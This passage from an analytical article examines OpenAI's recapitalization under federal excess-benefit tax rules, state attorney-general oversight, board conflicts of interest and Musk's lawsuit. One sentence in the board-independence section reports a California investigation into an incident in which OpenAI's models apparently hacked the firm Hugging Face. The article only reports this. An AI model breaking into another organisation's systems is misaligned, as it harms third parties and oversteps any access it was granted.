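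None of this affects the claim that insiders gained from the recapitalization itself. The nonprofit gave up its own profit rights in that transaction, so the IRS would not need to treat someone else's payment as the nonprofit's.

### How the IRS would judge a future grant

Altman could conceivably receive a grant of shares later, given his regret about the stock. If pay from OpenAI Group counts, the IRS would compare the total of his salary, benefits and shares with what similar enterprises ordinarily pay for similar services in similar circumstances. The regulation allows comparisons with taxable companies, so OpenAI could cite the pay packages of founders who run large technology businesses. His reported compensation for 2024 totaled about $114,000, so the result would depend almost entirely on the shares.

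A multibillion-dollar grant could pass this test if good comparisons supported it, but choosing them would be hard. Many technology founders own large stakes because they started the company as a business and kept part of it, not because they received shares as pay. Few of them work for a company that a charity controls.

According to the IRS's *Initial contract exception*, section 4958 does not apply to fixed payments under a binding written contract with someone who was not a disqualified person immediately before signing it. A finance chief hired from outside could therefore accept a generous fixed number of shares in a first contract without risking the tax. The contract could also use a formula tied to future revenue, provided nobody had discretion over the result. Altman has been an insider for years, so the exception would not cover a new grant to him.

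Fixed terms also help when the board seeks the rebuttable presumption. If the board keeps discretion over the amount, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the IRS use facts that arose after the contract to rebut the presumption. A bonus that directors could raise after a good year would be open to this kind of rebuttal.

On its 2024 return, the nonprofit reported that independent people had reviewed its top official's pay using comparable data and had documented the decision. It answered "No" to the same question about other officers and key employees. A grant to one of those officers without such a review would not be presumed reasonable, although it could still be.

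Congress also authorized the Treasury to write a special rule for pay based on a charity's revenue, but the Treasury never finished it. The section set aside for the rule was still marked "Reserved" in a copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile last checked in May 2025, almost 30 years after the law passed. Without that rule, the ordinary test of whether total pay was reasonable would apply to an executive's share of OpenAI's revenue.

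### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained to the IRS in July 2025, about three months before the recapitalization closed. According to TipRanks' *OpenAI Hit With IRS Complaint Over Alleged Tax Violations*, the group objected to Altman serving as both a director of the nonprofit and head of the business, and argued that he could gain hundreds of millions of dollars or more from OpenAI's deals with companies he had invested in. Coinlive (2025) names three of these companies: Helion (fusion), Retro Bio (biotechnology) and Stripe (payments).

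The complaint also covered other directors. Taylor's company Sierra resells OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's company Quora is an OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm owns data centers, which have risen in value with demand for AI.

On its 2024 return, OpenAI's nonprofit denied any excess benefit transaction that year and said it knew of no unreported ones from earlier years. Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury four months after the complaint. The nonprofit also denied any reportable business transactions with its directors or officers, or with companies in which they held more than 35 percent. It said it had a conflict of interest policy, required annual disclosures and monitored compliance. But the question about business transactions covers the nonprofit's own deals, while the complaint mostly concerns deals by the companies beneath it.

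The complaint raises a concern about equity for Altman, but no taxable event has resulted. Section 4958 applies to benefits that an insider has received, so a plan to grant shares is not enough. The IRS would need evidence of an actual grant or of another payment made in place of one.

To find an excess benefit involving the companies Altman invested in, the IRS would need a completed deal at an unfair price. A proposed investment in Helion shows what such a deal might look like. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, in which he had invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation, and given OpenAI about 1.4 percent of the company. If the earlier valuation had still been right,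 those shares would have been worth about $90 million at most, and OpenAI would have overpaid by more than $400 million. But Helion might really have become that much more valuable, and the reports cited in the letter describe a proposal, not a completed purchase.

The IRS would also have to show who received the excess. Helion would be a disqualified person only if insiders and their families together held more than 35 percent of its votes. Otherwise, the IRS would have to trace the benefit to Altman through his shares. Brockman's holdings could count toward the 35 percent. According to the committee's letter, Brockman has stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. OpenAI could not later relabel an overpayment as part of Altman's salary.

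The claims about Taylor and D'Angelo also depend on prices. Quora would receive an excess benefit only if it paid less for OpenAI's models than they were worth, and Sierra only if its resale terms were better than a comparable outsider could get. The IRS would again need to show that insiders held more than 35 percent of the company, or that the benefit passed through to the director. The claim about Ogunlesi is the weakest. A general rise in the value of data centers comes from the market, and the nonprofit provides no benefit by being part of that market, whereas a lease at an inflated rent would provide one.

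The directors' outside interests could do more to weaken the board's defense of the recapitalization. Sierra depends partly on OpenAI's products, and data center owners gain when OpenAI can raise more money for computing power. Whether those links created a conflict of interest in October 2025 depends on contracts and holdings the directors have not made public. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer whom Beaty interviewed, said regulators often defer to a board's business judgment when none of its members stands to gain financially. OpenAI could lose the presumption if even one director in the approving group had a conflict, whether or not that director received a benefit taxable under section 4958.

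## What can state attorneys general and the tax authority enforce?

A director who profits from a deal that is bad for the charity can face action under both state and federal law. The state attorney general enforces the charity's purpose and its directors' duties, and can ask a court to block or undo the deal, remove the director, or order repayment to the charity. Only the IRS can assess the federal tax under section 4958, but it cannot remove a director.

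Delaware and California both supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where Attorney General Kathy Jennings describes her role as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California claims authority because the nonprofit has its headquarters and holds charitable assets there.

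### The petition and OpenAI's reply

On April 9, 2025, while OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, a group of California nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (Blackwell, Aguilar, Kohli and colleagues, 2025) accused the nonprofit of failing to protect its charitable assets. The petitioners accepted that the 2019 restructuring was technically permissible, because it left the nonprofit's board in charge. But they argued that the board's control failed in November 2023, when staff and investors forced it to take Altman back.

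They also objected to a change in the nonprofit's stated purpose. Its original certificate of incorporation said it would seek to open source its technology "when applicable", and OpenAI removed that statement shortly after its partnership with Microsoft began. The petition cites *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, in which a California appeals court would not let a hospital corporation spend its assets on medical clinics, even if the clinics were desirable.

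The petition's federal tax argument is about the nonprofit's tax exemption, not section 4958. According to the petitioners, Microsoft had a right to up to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its investment, and then to 49 percent until it reached a cap of $92 billion. In the second stage, the nonprofit would get 2 percent. The petitioners concluded that investors were the charity's real beneficiaries and that its earnings were going to private parties, in violation of section 501(c)(3).

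This argument confuses private inurement with private benefit, since Microsoft was probably not an insider. Microsoft had also paid billions of dollars for its share.

The petitioners wanted a court to halt the restructuring and move the nonprofit's assets to independent charities. They wanted the valuation to include the value of control and to be at least $97.4 billion, the amount of Musk's bid. Their model was California in the 1990s, when regulators required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to fund new foundations.

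OpenAI's lawyers replied on May 15, ten days after the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. They said the nonprofit's main assets were its equity interests in the business, which nobody had diverted. The proposed remedies assumed the nonprofit would lose control, which was no longer going to happen, and the health cases relied on a California statute about health facilities.

On the tax argument, the lawyers said a charity may work through a for-profit company that benefits employees and investors, as long as the charity keeps control. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The comparison is imperfect because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its for-profit company, so no outside shareholders receive any of the profits. The lawyers also quoted the California Department of Justice, which had written a month earlier that questions about the nonprofit's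 exemption should "be determined by the Internal Revenue Service".

The reply is convincing about the remedies, since OpenAI had dropped the plan challenged in the petition. But the lawyers wrote the reply five months before the exchange of shares, so their statement that nobody had diverted the nonprofit's equity doesn't show that the nonprofit later got a fair price for it.

### Why a fair price may not be enough

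Even a generous price would not have settled whether state law allowed the nonprofit to change its purpose. Chan Loui and Horwitz argue in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) that a charity's founders make a public promise about its purpose, which the board cannot sell. To redirect the assets, the board typically needs a court to find that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The new purpose must be as close as possible to the old one.

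OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Chan Loui and Horwitz thought that impracticability was the only arguable ground, and that investors' dislike of the nonprofit structure would probably not persuade a court. They wrote that the nonprofit's purpose was to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. They also doubted that grants for health care, education and science, which OpenAI was then proposing as the nonprofit's future work, were close enough to that purpose.

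They were writing about the December 2024 plan. The final deal avoids much of their objection, because the nonprofit keeps control and OpenAI Group has the same mission. Their argument would matter again if OpenAI tried to change that mission, or if the nonprofit gave up its Class N stock and became only a grantmaker.

### What the states agreed to

Jennings began her review in October 2024. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. One of her aims was to ensure that the deal treated the nonprofit fairly, both financially and in its access to technology. On October 28, 2025, she issued a statement of no objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's announcement lists OpenAI's commitments on control and safety but includes none of Moelis's findings.

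Jennings would have had trouble issuing that statement if Moelis had told her the price was plainly unfair, so Moelis's involvement is some evidence in OpenAI's favor. The strength of that evidence depends on whether Moelis assigned a value to the profits above the caps.

California's memorandum, dated the day before, is more explicit about what the state relied on. In paragraph 22, the Attorney General agrees not to object, relying on OpenAI's representations, including that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement applies only if OpenAI's circumstances have not materially changed, OpenAI has left out no material facts, and the nonprofit's board approves the deal. In paragraph 28, the Attorney General says he is relying solely on what OpenAI provided and "reserves all rights and waives none".

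If OpenAI turned out to have withheld an important valuation, California could argue that its agreement not to object no longer held. The state would have a harder time making that argument if it had seen all the relevant evidence and later decided that the price was too low.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

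The concessions matter partly because the states have little direct power over how OpenAI Group's directors weigh the mission against profit. As the *Petition for Attorney General Action* pointed out, Delaware law lets only shareholders with a substantial stake sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance those interests. The nonprofit has such a stake, but it would have to sue a board made up almost entirely of its own directors. California, however, can take a dispute over the memorandum's terms to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

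### What the terms leave out

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

California can hire experts to review such a step at the nonprofit's expense, and a notice that omits required information does not count.

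The list does not specifically include a grant of shares to an executive, a contract with a company that a director partly owns, or a sale of the nonprofit's ordinary shares that leaves control unchanged. Any of these could produce an excess benefit. California could still raise them at its quarterly meetings with OpenAI Group's senior managers, or investigate under its general powers, but it might learn of a deal only afterward.

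OpenAI Group's compensation committee would instead decide executive equity. Paragraph 16 requires the committee to include only independent directors, but it does not mention equity. Under paragraph 15, OpenAI Group's board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence, but the IRS would not have to accept the board's judgment. For a grant to Altman to qualify for the rebuttable presumption, the committee's members would have to pass the tax regulation's own test for conflicts.

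Neither state's decision binds the IRS. The only parties to the memorandum are the nonprofit and California's attorney general, and a state cannot settle a federal tax that it has no power to assess. The tests also differ, because a financial adviser can call a price fair if it falls within a reasonable range, whereas section 4958 taxes any excess over fair market value. Moelis's analysis can support the rebuttable presumption only if the nonprofit's board had it and relied on it before approving the deal. The IRS could still consider the states' reviews as evidence, and any insider facing the tax would surely cite them.

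### Board independence one year on

Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the agreements point by point in early September 2026. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the nonprofit, and it had not yet named one. It had added two directors in July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but each joined both boards and runs a company that buys OpenAI's products.

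The group counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It rated the promise of a majority-independent board "potentially noncompliant". It conceded that OpenAI meets the requirement if independence is defined narrowly, because Altman is the only director who works for the company. The memorandum's wording also rules out relationships that could compromise a director's judgment, but it lets the board decide which relationships those are, so a violation would be hard to prove.

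Not For Private Gain also found no public confirmation that the compensation committee and two other required committees existed, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy. The group asked the company to say in its first annual report which directors it considers independent and why.

OpenAI soon fixed one of these problems. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would join the nonprofit's board. He is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, acknowledges that the appointment met the requirement about six weeks early but objects that nine of 11 directors still serve on both boards.

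The appointment could be useful under section 4958. If Kolter and Christiano have no conflicts of interest, the nonprofit could ask them to serve as the independent committee that approves a future deal with an insider. That would not fix any flaw in how the board approved the October 2025 exchange.

Conflicts of interest over particular contracts have continued. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held equity in Cerebras. As with Helion, the tax would depend on whether OpenAI overpaid and who gained. For an attorney general, it would also matter who approved the contract and whether the directors with stakes stayed out of the decision.

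Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public. California has announced an investigation of OpenAI, but it concerns an incident in which the company's models hacked another firm, Hugging Face. Neither Bonta nor Jennings is publicly known to have accused OpenAI of breaking the terms on board independence.

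### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk, who had given the nonprofit roughly $45 million in its early years, tried to enforce its original purpose himself. He sued in August 2024, arguing that a nonprofit cannot abandon its founding mandate. He also asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf, but the state refused in April 2025.

Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The outcome didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. It also has little bearing on the price the nonprofit received in October 2025, since that exchange took place more than a year after he sued. The attorneys general can still bring their own cases. Enforcement of section 4958 is also unaffected, because a private person cannot sue to collect the tax.

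The trial produced sworn testimony that regulators can use, including Brockman's account of his stake. Some of it helps OpenAI. Kolter testified that his committee twice formally asked for a delay in releasing a model and met no resistance, which is evidence that the nonprofit has some real power over the business.

### How the IRS would pursue a case

Anyone can report a charity to the IRS on Form 13909 and attach evidence, but the agency does not have to investigate. The Midas Project's complaint predated the recapitalization, so it could not include evidence of what insiders finally received.

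A person with inside knowledge can instead file Form 211 to claim a reward, generally 15 to 30 percent of what the IRS collects if more than $2 million is in dispute. If the IRS collected the $750 million first tax in the earlier hypothetical, the reward could exceed $112 million, which gives someone who has seen the list of profit caps a strong incentive to file.

Section 6103 of the tax code keeps taxpayers' information secret, so the IRS cannot tell a complainant whether it opened an examination or what it found. An insider could pay the tax without the public learning of it, although the nonprofit would have to report a known excess benefit transaction on its public return. A dispute becomes public if the insider takes it to court, as the Caracci family did. The IRS may tell a state attorney general, on request, that it has proposed a section 4958 tax, so Bonta or Jennings could know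 of a case that isn't public.

No IRS action against OpenAI or its insiders under section 4958 is publicly known, but because of the secrecy rules, this is only weak evidence that none exists.

The IRS generally has three years to assess the tax from the date the charity files its return for the year of the deal. It has six years if the return does not adequately disclose the deal's existence and nature. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026) cites a New York Times report of December 1, 2026 on the nonprofit's latest filing. If the nonprofit filed that return in November 2026, the IRS has until November 2029, or November 2032 if the disclosure was inadequate. Disclosure might be inadequate if the return listed the nonprofit's new shares but not what insiders received.

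These time limits probably bar the IRS from applying the section 4958 tax to the stake that Brockman reportedly received in 2018. If the nonprofit filed its return for that year on time, even the six-year period ended by about November 2025. The main exception would be any part that vested later, because an unvested benefit counts as received when it vests. The October 2025 exchange is still open to challenge.

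The IRS can also revoke the charity's exemption. Treasury regulations tell it to consider:

- how large the excess benefit was compared with the charity's regular work
- whether it happened more than once
- whether the charity had safeguards
- whether the charity corrected the deal or tried to

In one of the regulations' examples, a museum loses its tax exemption after art dealers take over its board and it spends much of its revenue buying art from them at inflated prices. In a second version, the museum keeps its exemption after new trustees replace the dealers, adopt a conflict of interest policy and try to recover the money.

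In deciding whether to revoke the nonprofit's tax exemption, the IRS would count only the insiders' part of a $100 billion shortfall. It would compare that part with the nonprofit's charitable work, which according to Not For Private Gain includes plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year. A serious effort to recover the insiders' part would weigh in the nonprofit's favor. Revocation could leave the nonprofit owing income tax when it sold its shares, but it would not release the remaining assets for private use. The nonprofit's original certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicates its property to its charitable purposes, and the attorneys general could still enforce that commitment.
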